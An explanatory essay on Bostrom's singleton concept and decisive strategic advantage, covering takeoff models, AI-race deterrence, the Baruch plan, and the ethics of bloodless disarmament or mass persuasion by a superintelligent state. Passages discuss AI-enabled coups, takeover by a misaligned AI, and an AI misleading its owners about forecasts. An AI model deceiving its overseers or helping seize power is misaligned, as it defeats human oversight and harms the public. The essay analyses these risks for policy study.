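# Bostrom's singleton and decisive strategic advantage, and the argument over using AI to change foreign governments

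## What a singleton is, and why Bostrom thought it could be good or bad

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s. It is now used in the debate about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A practical question behind that debate is whether a state that alone held superintelligence could remake the governments of other countries, and whether it should. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain enough power to neutralize every rival easily. The paper cites Bostrom's definition of a singleton when it describes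 the end of this scenario, in which the winner's dominance becomes permanent.

Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), a seven-page journal article. He had published some informal remarks on the subject in 2002 and wrote them up in 2005. In the article, he discusses AI as only one of several technologies and hardly mentions foreign policy.

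### The definition and some hard cases

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. His singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It may have these powers and seldom use them. His earlier definition in *Existential Risks* (2002) required only one independent agent at the highest level of organization, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gave much the same definition.

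A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided no other entity could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. Another example is a moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check on each other, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join, and the code might spread to everyone. It would then be a singleton if it prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

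A world government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one type of singleton. All the types can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but no party can bring that about alone. Bostrom wanted one word for such different arrangements because he thought that intelligent species with this ability might develop very differently in the long run from species without it. Because the term is so broad, someone who predicts that AI will lead to a singleton has not said whether it would be democratic.

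The United States was the world's leading power in 1991, but it was not a singleton. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand, a line that Amadori and colleagues quote. In 1991 the columnist Charles Krauthammer, in The New Republic's *The Lonely Superpower*, described a "unipolar" world with the United States at its apex and no rival in immediate prospect. But he granted that the Soviet Union kept some military, diplomatic and political power, though all of it was in rapid decline. He also expected a world of several great powers to return after some decades, which a singleton would be able to prevent.

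The United States also lacked the second power, since it could not set taxes in France or redraw the world's borders as it pleased. Its decision to leave Saddam Hussein in office after routing Iraq in six weeks is weaker evidence than it looks. By Krauthammer's account in The New Republic, President Bush spared Saddam rather than risk Iraq breaking up, and an agency can decline to use a power it has. The Pentagon's planning is better evidence. *Choosing Primacy* (2018) recounts that early in 1992 the Pentagon's policy office drafted a strategy for maintaining and extending the supremacy that the Soviet collapse had given the United States, and that the draft soon leaked to the newspapers. The drafters treated supremacy as something that policy had to maintain and that others might take away.

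Bostrom says that a government ruling the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies within reach elsewhere in the solar system, because it would not control them. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. In a note to his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggested how a singleton could spread into space and remain one. It would send out only colonizers who fundamentally wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants, and it could delay wide colonization until it had the technology to ensure this.

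It is harder to say whether a treaty body that can enforce exactly one rule, such as a ban on some weapon, is a singleton. It solves one coordination problem, but it cannot tax anyone or allocate territory, and a state that respected the ban could still destroy it by other means, so it seems to fail both parts of the definition. Yet Bostrom also allowed that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that hardly disturbs the lives of its inhabitants. That is consistent with the definition if a minimal singleton holds far more power than it uses, which the treaty body does not. The answer is less clear if the one rule forbids every means of overthrowing the body itself. The body would then be supreme without governing much, and the definition is too loose to rule it out, since Bostrom's own example of a moral code has no obvious way of levying taxes either.

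### Singletons and regime change

Regime change is the replacement of a country's government or form of government by an outside power. Regime change and the creation of a singleton can each happen without the other, but they are easy to confuse because an agency strong enough to rule the world could presumably replace any government in it.

A singleton might leave existing societies much as they are. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many independent agents pursuing their own goals, and he thinks a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. A monarchy and a republic could both continue under it as long as neither could threaten the agency at the top. They would lose the final say over matters such as war, and perhaps little else. Toppling a foreign government, by contrast, takes only a local advantage. Tanzania was not close to ruling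 the world when its army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979.

A state might also use force abroad with neither aim. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that a powerful nation or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to act unilaterally against a country that endangers humanity. His example is a machine that can build almost any structure atom by atom, including tiny self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere. Most nations accept controls on the machine, but some refuse despite every effort to persuade them. Bostrom wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction then overrides the normal prohibition on violating sovereignty, and the coalition may strike first.

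But he said the intervention should go no further than reducing the threat to an acceptable level, and that it might even be right to compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no blame. By that standard, an outside power could justify replacing a government only if nothing milder would remove the danger, and not merely to give the country better institutions.

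### What a singleton could solve, and what it could ruin

Bostrom held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. In their favour, he listed four coordination problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level of decision-making. One is the arms race, which is costly even without a war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. A more remote one is a race to colonize space. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton the racers would use up the resources they were racing for.

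Bostrom worked out the case for a singleton most fully for a third problem, undesirable evolution. In a 2004 paper, he asks the reader to imagine minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spent some of their time on art, play or friendship would produce less than minds that only worked, and would gradually lose ground to them. In the end there might be nothing but drudgery, or no conscious minds at all. A single country could tax the pure workers and subsidize the rest, but rival countries without such a policy would outgrow it, and the same selection would resume among countries. Bostrom argued that if evolution takes this course by default, only a singleton could prevent it, because only an agency with no outside competitors could keep such a policy going. He did not claim that evolution would take this course.

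The fourth problem, which bears directly on superintelligence and foreign governments, is that a single state, elite group or individual might obtain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. (Bostrom later used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.) He noticed that the winner might itself form a singleton, but answered that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more equitably. A state that already holds the lead therefore cannot use this argument to justify its own rule, because it is the danger that an earlier singleton would have averted. It would need some other argument to show that it would govern the world fairly.

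The main risk is that a singleton turns out to be bad, because a whole civilization would go bad with it. In a world of many states, Bostrom observes, several processes limit the damage a bad state can do. Better-run competitors may overtake it, and other states might invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, technology from abroad may filter in, and flourishing societies elsewhere may inspire reform or revolution. None of these processes would limit the damage from a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

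Both sides of the argument over regime change can cite Bostrom's mention of invasion. A defender of intervention can say that Bostrom counted outside force among the things that protect people from a ruinous government. An opponent can answer that this protection depends on there being many independent states, so a power that used superintelligence to control every government would remove it for everyone, including its own citizens. The opponent's reading of the passage is better, since Bostrom is describing what a singleton would destroy. But the objection applies only to world rule, not to a state that toppled one tyranny and left the rest of the world independent. Neither side can use the passage to show whether a particular invasion would be wise, because Bostrom gives the point one short sentence and doesn't discuss how often invasions leave a country better governed.

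A bad singleton might also last forever. Bostrom thought that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could become good enough to prevent any internal challenge. He had already listed a stable, repressive world government among the existential risks, which he defined as those that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2002 he wrote that a small group could conceivably form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could select its goals. But a singleton would also need stability to end arms races for good, which it could not do if rivals could bring it down.

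Bostrom also warned that creating a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation tried to do it by force in a multipolar world, one with several independent powers at the top level. He said that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly and risky too. The warning about force depends on the opponents having significant power of their own, so it is a much stronger argument against an attempt by a state with a modest lead than by one with an overwhelming lead.

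### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question, but thought it more likely true than not.

Bostrom pointed first to a historical trend toward larger political units. People have gone from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. He also expected some technologies to help one form, including reliable lie detection, better communications and AI. A breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. Or people might come to want a singleton if the problems that only a singleton can solve became more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led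 to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

The historical argument seems the weakest of these. Larger political units have formed many times, but always with other units outside them, and nobody has yet seen a few powers become one. The trend has also reversed at times. In a 1991 essay in The New Republic, Krauthammer named the break-up of large multinational states, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, as one of two great challenges for the coming decades. Bostrom reasonably cautioned against judging the prospects of a singleton by "ephemeral trends in current international affairs", but a hypothesis that one will form eventually, with no date given, is very hard to test, since another century of rivalry between states would not refute it.

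Evidence that power will stay divided permanently would count against the singleton hypothesis. Bostrom mentions that cryptography may make strongly centralized control harder, and that people might resist a singleton if they see that its harms would outweigh its benefits. Independent space settlements would also count against the hypothesis if they were founded before any singleton existed and could defend themselves against Earth. Humanity may also not survive long enough to form a singleton. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but some of the disasters he had in mind are themselves bad singletons, so that figure cannot simply be subtracted from the probability of a singleton.

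## How a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage

In 2006 Bostrom mentioned that one way a singleton could form was through a breakthrough in AI that put one agency far ahead of everyone else. He developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor could have this advantage without using it. Bostrom wrote mostly about AI "projects", which could be anything from a small team to a state programme. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an online essay that credits him with coining the term, applies the idea to states, as the thesis that some AI technology could give a modern superpower such an advantage.

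Under this definition, a state with a decisive strategic advantage could force its will on every rival and survive the attempt. Military superiority, economic leadership and the power to destroy a rival are not enough. A state with a military edge can expect to win particular wars, as the United States could against Iraq in 1991, but other states may still be able to resist or deter it. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but cannot overrule China or Russia. Russia could destroy most American cities, but it cannot make Americans obey it, because the United States would destroy Russia in return.

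Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Only a "strategic monopoly", in which the state had also overturned the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate, would meet Bostrom's definition.

It is hard to say whether the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 was a decisive strategic advantage. Readers argued about it in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany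 in 1941 and 1942. The reply is persuasive, since the United States had only a few bombs, which had to get past Soviet air defences, and it is not obvious that the destruction they could cause would have allowed it to rule.

### Takeoff and the crossover point

Takeoff is the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom defines it as starting when a machine matches a representative adult with access to the usual information sources and technology, and ending at "strong superintelligence", which is far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. During takeoff the AI may pass the crossover point, after which most of its improvement comes from its own work rather than outside effort.

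Bostrom explained the speed of a takeoff with a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the formula qualitative, since its quantities have no agreed units, but it shows why the crossover point matters. A better AI adds only a little effort before crossover, when most of the effort comes from people, but much more afterward, which improves the AI further. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to the AI's ability, that ability grows exponentially.

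Bostrom granted that recalcitrance can rise, because people often make the easiest improvements first. But he thought it could also be very low around human level, for instance if only one insight was still missing. He concluded that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive.

Grace also argued that a very wide gap is more likely to open after crossover than before it. Before crossover, most of a project's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, which is probably improving about as fast.

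### How long a lead would have to be

Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies and counted how many months the second country took to acquire each one after the first. The lag was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Based on these lags, a leader in AI might be a few weeks to a few years ahead. Six cases are too few to estimate how likely a lead of any given length is, and all six were races between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were each spending heavily to keep up with the other.

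Whether such a lead is enough depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started, so even the one-month lag would be enough. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, several projects would probably advance together and none would be far enough ahead. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, either outcome is possible. Bostrom still thought in *Superintelligence* that explosive growth after crossover made the leader more likely to gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

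Bostrom gives an example of a moderate takeoff that lasts twelve months, nine to reach crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its nearest follower. The table adds a second follower, not in his book, that is only two months behind.

| | Leader | Follower six months behind | Follower two months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 2 |
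| Crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 | Month 11 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 14 |

With a six-month lead, the two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes at month 12, three months before the follower reaches crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to disable its competitors. With a two-month lead, the follower reaches crossover at month 11, a month before the leader finishes.

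In this model, the leader finishes before the follower's crossover only if its lead is longer than the final phase, which lasts three months here. The nine months before crossover make no difference because both projects go through them. Five of Bostrom's six historical lags are longer than three months, two of them by a single month.

A follower that passes the crossover point in time may still be far behind. Suppose, for illustration, that ability grows tenfold in each month of the final phase. At month 12 the leader is a thousand times as capable as it was at crossover. A follower two months behind is only ten times as capable as it was at crossover, so the leader is ahead by a factor of a hundred. The follower's crossover is therefore a convenient marker, but the gap depends on how much extra ability a month's lead gives, and nobody knows that in advance.

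The model also assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader. One of Grace's readers asked why a government that could see the leader's code would not run it. Another answered that the code might depend on the leader's hardware, and that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. These obstacles seem more likely to delay the follower than to keep it behind permanently, though a delay could be enough in a three-month race.

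### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Many people doubt that one project could be stronger than all the others combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases them as expecting something like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects, plenty of trade and theft of technology, and coalitions that counterbalance the leader. When Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence could out-innovate the rest of the world, the usual reply was that the rest of the world would be having its own intelligence explosion. Bostrom's example partly addresses this reply because both of its projects are taking off, but it includes only one follower, while the doubters are thinking of everyone else combined.

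Proponents of gradual growth often cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, he argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. He thought a small group with a technical lead would still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its lead was big enough to make up for its size. The group would usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

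If anything, his number overstates the team's position. World output in 2014 was roughly $80 trillion, so a billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 would be about an eighth of it. Christiano himself said in the discussion that the team would have only a modest fraction of the total. One reader objected that the team would not need half the economy if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what it did not make. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought a government was more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to plunder the world.

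He did allow that the relative value of resources could change suddenly. If the capacity to do AI research quickly went from a small share of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

The objection is much weaker when the party in the lead is a large state. The following arithmetic is not Christiano's. To match the combined output of all its rivals, if their output stays the same, a party with a share *s* of world output must multiply its productivity by (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. That factor is about 80,000 for a billion-dollar team in 2014, three for a state with a quarter of world output, and one, meaning no gain is needed, for a coalition with half.

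The last case also shows how little the calculation proves. The United States and its treaty allies already produce around half of the world's output, yet they cannot dictate to a country with nuclear weapons. The threefold gain would have to reach farms, factories and shipyards as well as AI laboratories, and it would have to be sixfold if rivals doubled their own productivity in the meantime. The arithmetic does show that size, the heart of Christiano's objection, would not stop a superpower. He allowed for this when he wrote that technology-sharing in wartime might stop at a handful of competing factions.

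### Rivals might not wait

In Bostrom's example, the follower spends the year improving its own AI. But a state six months behind in AI would still have its spies, armed forces and nuclear weapons, and might use some of them to stop the leader.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state races to build superintelligence, it could lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and be able to threaten their survival. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the leader, expecting this, has reason not to try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because the victim would strike back. One difference is that nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas the sabotage would have to come before any state had become dominant.

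Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They also cite precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened and both rivals got the bomb, so the precedents are better evidence that states consider prevention than that they carry it out.

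*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, collects objections that are mostly about whether the threat would work. Delaney splits the theory into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first is that China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which he defines as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. The second is that China will then act, and delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States will back down.

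Each claim is open to doubt. China may fail to foresee what a new technology will do, even if its spies report accurately on the research. It may trust its nuclear weapons to survive an early superintelligence, or expect to catch up by stealing trained models, though Delaney notes that having fewer chips could hold it back even with the same models. There is no clear red line, since research speeds up gradually and a leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Sabotage might start a war with a nuclear power. The United States might dismiss the threats as a bluff.

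Delaney answers some of the objections. He argues that states can deter without a bright line, as NATO deters Russian aircraft without saying exactly when it would fire. He puts the three claims at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each given the ones before, so the chance that all three hold is about 25%. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that a leader should take the risk of sabotage seriously and that no one should count on it happening.

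In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead. If a follower delayed the leader by six months and lost no time itself, both would finish at month 18. But Delaney expects that China would provoke an escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. If so, deterrence would be more likely to lead to a joint slowdown than to a closer race.

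The theory rests partly on fear of regime change. Delaney observes that the United States has sometimes sought to replace governments that challenged its core interests, so China would not expect to keep its sovereignty once America had a decisive advantage. An American promise to leave China's government alone might help a little, but it would be hard to believe, because the United States would no longer face the pressures that make states keep their promises once it had the advantage. He considers one remedy in which the United States writes into its AI systems' instructions that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments.

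### The evidence in late 2026

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

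The public figures on acceleration depend a good deal on method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Acceleration need not come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

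METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI supplies 40% of current progress, which is short of crossover. If the pace has tripled, the share is 53%. This rough calculation probably understates AI's contribution. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic may therefore be close to the crossover point, on either side. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

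To estimate how far followers trail the leader, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best publicly available proprietary models. When the weights of the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on November 4, a proprietary model had first reached its score 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using a different measure, put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months.

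Of these gaps, 64 days is shorter than the three-month final phase in Bostrom's example, 93 days is almost exactly as long, and 177 days is close to his six months. But he chose three months as an illustration, and nobody has measured how long a real final phase would last. Faster research also makes each month of lead worth more, since at double speed a three-month gap represents as much progress as a six-month gap did before.

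If AI were already helping one company pull ahead of its competitors, the gap should be widening. Raschka's figures show no steady widening. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. But these figures cover only public models, and a company may reach the same scores much earlier in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the case for acceleration at Anthropic rests partly on unreleased models, without which progress could look like a single jump. A decisive lead might therefore not appear in public rankings until late.

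The gap between open and closed models is also not a gap between countries, and neither benchmarks nor research speed measures the power to dominate. To gain that power from a few months' lead, a state would have to build weapons, defences and industry before its rivals caught up or intervened, and find a way to counter their nuclear forces. It would also need control of the AI. Grace observed that all the copies of an AI might together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties could control different copies. The lead that Raschka measured belongs to companies that sell their models to the public, which Christiano described as the usual outcome.

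## From decisive advantage to world government

A state with a decisive strategic advantage would still have to decide whether to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a power with superintelligence would be more likely than earlier powers to go on and form a singleton. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States may have been able to dominate the world after 1945, but it did not form a singleton.
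2. Five things can hold a human organization back: diminishing returns to resources, decision rules that do not maximize anything, uncertainty about the outcome, fear of betrayal by insiders, and cost.
3. All five would be weaker or absent for a power with superintelligence.
4. Such a power is therefore more likely to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton.

Bostrom gives no probability, and makes a separate claim about when such a takeover would be morally acceptable. The third premise is the doubtful one, because most of his support for it concerns an AI acting on its own behalf, and a government that owns an AI is in a different position.

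### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Bostrom describes two ways it could have tried to form a singleton in those years. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatened a first strike, and carried it out if necessary, to destroy the industry behind any new nuclear programme. Or it could have used its arsenal as a bargaining chip to negotiate a United Nations without vetoes, which would hold the only nuclear weapons and could do whatever was necessary to stop countries from building their own.

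Both ideas had supporters at the time. Bostrom names Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as advocates of the hard line, though he qualifies the usual story in his notes. Russell seems for a few years to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, which is different from wanting a war. Von Neumann reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Bostrom allows that von Neumann may have said this to impress the hawks in Washington.

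The United States tried a version of the milder course in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to a State Department report from that March. The report proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be at a great disadvantage if the system broke down. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal in June, made it harsher by removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters and demanding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets early, while the United States gave up little until later and could still back out, which Zaidi and Dafoe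 call a "hidden U.S. veto".

In Bostrom's account, Stalin rejected Baruch's plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The Soviet counterproposal kept the veto and required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. In December the United Nations commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

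The voting rules were probably not the main obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a veto would have been worth little in a crisis, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Stalin was working on his own bomb and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might lock in the American lead even briefly. The Americans were hardly more committed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 Washington had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

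This history is weak evidence that something held the United States back from ruling the world, since it had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947 and may never have had the power to do so. The failure of the Baruch plan is more instructive, because the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly to an international body, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, saw the offer as a way to make the American lead permanent.

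### What would still restrain a state

Most people and governments value each extra unit of wealth or territory less than the last. Bostrom's example is a state offered a 10% chance of expanding tenfold and a 90% chance of losing all its territory. On average it would end up with as much land as before, but hardly any government would accept. Suppose the value of territory rises with its square root. Ten times the land is worth only about 3.2 times as much, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 32%. An AI that valued every unit equally would accept anything above 10%. One of Grace's readers explained American restraint in the same way, suggesting that the United States would have turned down a 50-50 gamble between world hegemony and destruction.

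A government that owned a superintelligence would presumably still be averse to risk, but if the AI raised the chance of success to 95%, a cautious government would have much less reason to refuse. If a rival was about to catch up, waiting might look riskier than acting. Some human wants also don't have diminishing returns. Bostrom points out that no amount of wealth can satisfy everyone who wants to be the richest, and the same goes for governments that want to be the strongest.

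Human organizations also follow rules that do not maximize anything. They settle for an adequate result, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as they think their role requires. Bostrom says that an AI need not have such limits, though its developers might give it some. Acquiring an AI would not remove a state's moral limits as long as the people who hold them still made the decisions. These limits can also grow stronger. Bostrom remarks that threatening a nuclear first strike, which prominent intellectuals once recommended, now seems "borderline silly or morally obscene".

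Uncertainty about the results would probably fall. Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate to take an irreversible step that nobody has taken before. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might foresee the results more clearly. Its owners would have to trust its forecast, though, and an AI with goals of its own might have reason to mislead them. Even if it answered honestly, they would still have to judge whether a world under one government is worth having.

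Bostrom illustrates the fear of betrayal with a group of 100 people. If 60 seize power and shut out the rest, 35 of the 60 might then shut out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 might shut out the remaining 15. Each of the 100 therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. A single unified AI doesn't have this problem, but Bostrom grants in a note that a group of people controlling an AI might, unless they found new ways to bind themselves to an agreement.

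AI could also remove this restraint by making the other fifty-nine members of the group in Bostrom's example unnecessary to the plotter. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all this work, that person could seize power with very few supporters and later replace even those.

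Davidson and colleagues write mainly about domestic coups and make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. But they warn that a successful coup in the leading AI country could lead to effective control of the world. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues on how a country might gain such dominance, and Bostrom on the separate danger that a misaligned AI might seize power itself.

Their point also applies to a government that came to power lawfully. An order to subdue other countries would normally pass through thousands of officers and officials, some of whom would object, leak it or resign. If AI systems replaced them, the only moral limits left might be those of the few people giving the orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person direct enough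 of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. The safeguards are also meant to stop a seizure of power at home, so they might not work if a president and a legislature agreed to dominate other countries.

### Disarmament by button or by persuasion

Cost is the only one of the five restraints that Bostrom discusses with a nation in mind. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably costly even during the American monopoly. But he imagines two cases in which a technological lead removes nearly all of that cost. In one, a nation can disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody killed or injured and almost no damage to infrastructure or the environment. In the other, its lead is even greater, and it gets the others to disarm voluntarily by using extremely effective advertising and propaganda to persuade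 a great majority of their people of the virtues of global unity.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) repeats Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage almost word for word. It lists what the first developer of superintelligence might quickly achieve, including bloodless disarmament, automating more than 99% of the economy, and stopping everyone else from building superintelligence. The author calls this speculative but plausible. If a state could do these things, the likely losses from a takeover would no longer deter it much. Bostrom's conclusion would then be reasonable for a state as well as for an independent AI, though it would still depend on the state's leaders being willing to take over.

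Neither of Bostrom's cases is regime change in itself. Pressing the button would leave every government in office but unable to resist what came next. Some might fall anyway, since a ruler who depends on the army to control the population could not stay in power long without it. If a government refused to disarm and its newly persuaded people removed it, the persuasion campaign would have let an outside power bring about regime change without sending troops.

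A world government set up after one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage would require regime change only if government had to be representative at every level, because many monarchies and one-party states could not continue under that requirement.

### The moral claim and its conditions

Bostrom then considers a state that turns a temporary advantage into a permanent singleton in order to benefit everyone, for example by replacing arms races and rivalry between nations with an effective, fair and representative world government. He writes that in this case "it is not clear that there would be even a cogent moral objection" to doing so.

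Bostrom's claim concerns a takeover that causes almost no deaths or damage, though his wording doesn't make clear whether this describes both of his cases or only the campaign. The state must also intend to benefit everybody, which rules out a government that topples its rivals for its own security. Bostrom says only that he sees no clear objection, which is weaker than saying that the takeover would be right. In the next paragraph he adds that whether the takeover is desirable depends on what the singleton would be like and how the world would go without one.

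These conditions are easy to leave out. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a popular retelling of the chapter in Dialogue Review, the magazine's editor writes that it is unclear whether the global public would even object morally to an all-powerful AI singleton. The editor omits the good intention and the fair government, and replaces a question about ethics with one about public opinion.

Taken literally, though, Bostrom's claim sets too weak a condition. It requires the intention to benefit everybody and mentions fair government only as an example, but people with good intentions can build a bad singleton. The claim is more plausible if the world government must actually be fair.

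Even then, it is doubtful whether agreement won by the campaign would count as consent. A superintelligence that could persuade almost anyone could presumably have persuaded them to accept a bad world government too, so their agreement would be poor evidence that this one was good. A defender can answer that nobody makes political decisions free of influence, that many people have heard little but their own rulers' propaganda, and that a true argument is not manipulation just because it persuades people. This is a good defence of a campaign that makes only true claims and lets equally capable AI systems argue the other side. But a state that allowed such a debate might lose it, whereas in Bostrom's example the campaign succeeds. Pressing the button involves no consent, so anyone who defends it must hold that a large enough benefit makes consent unnecessary.

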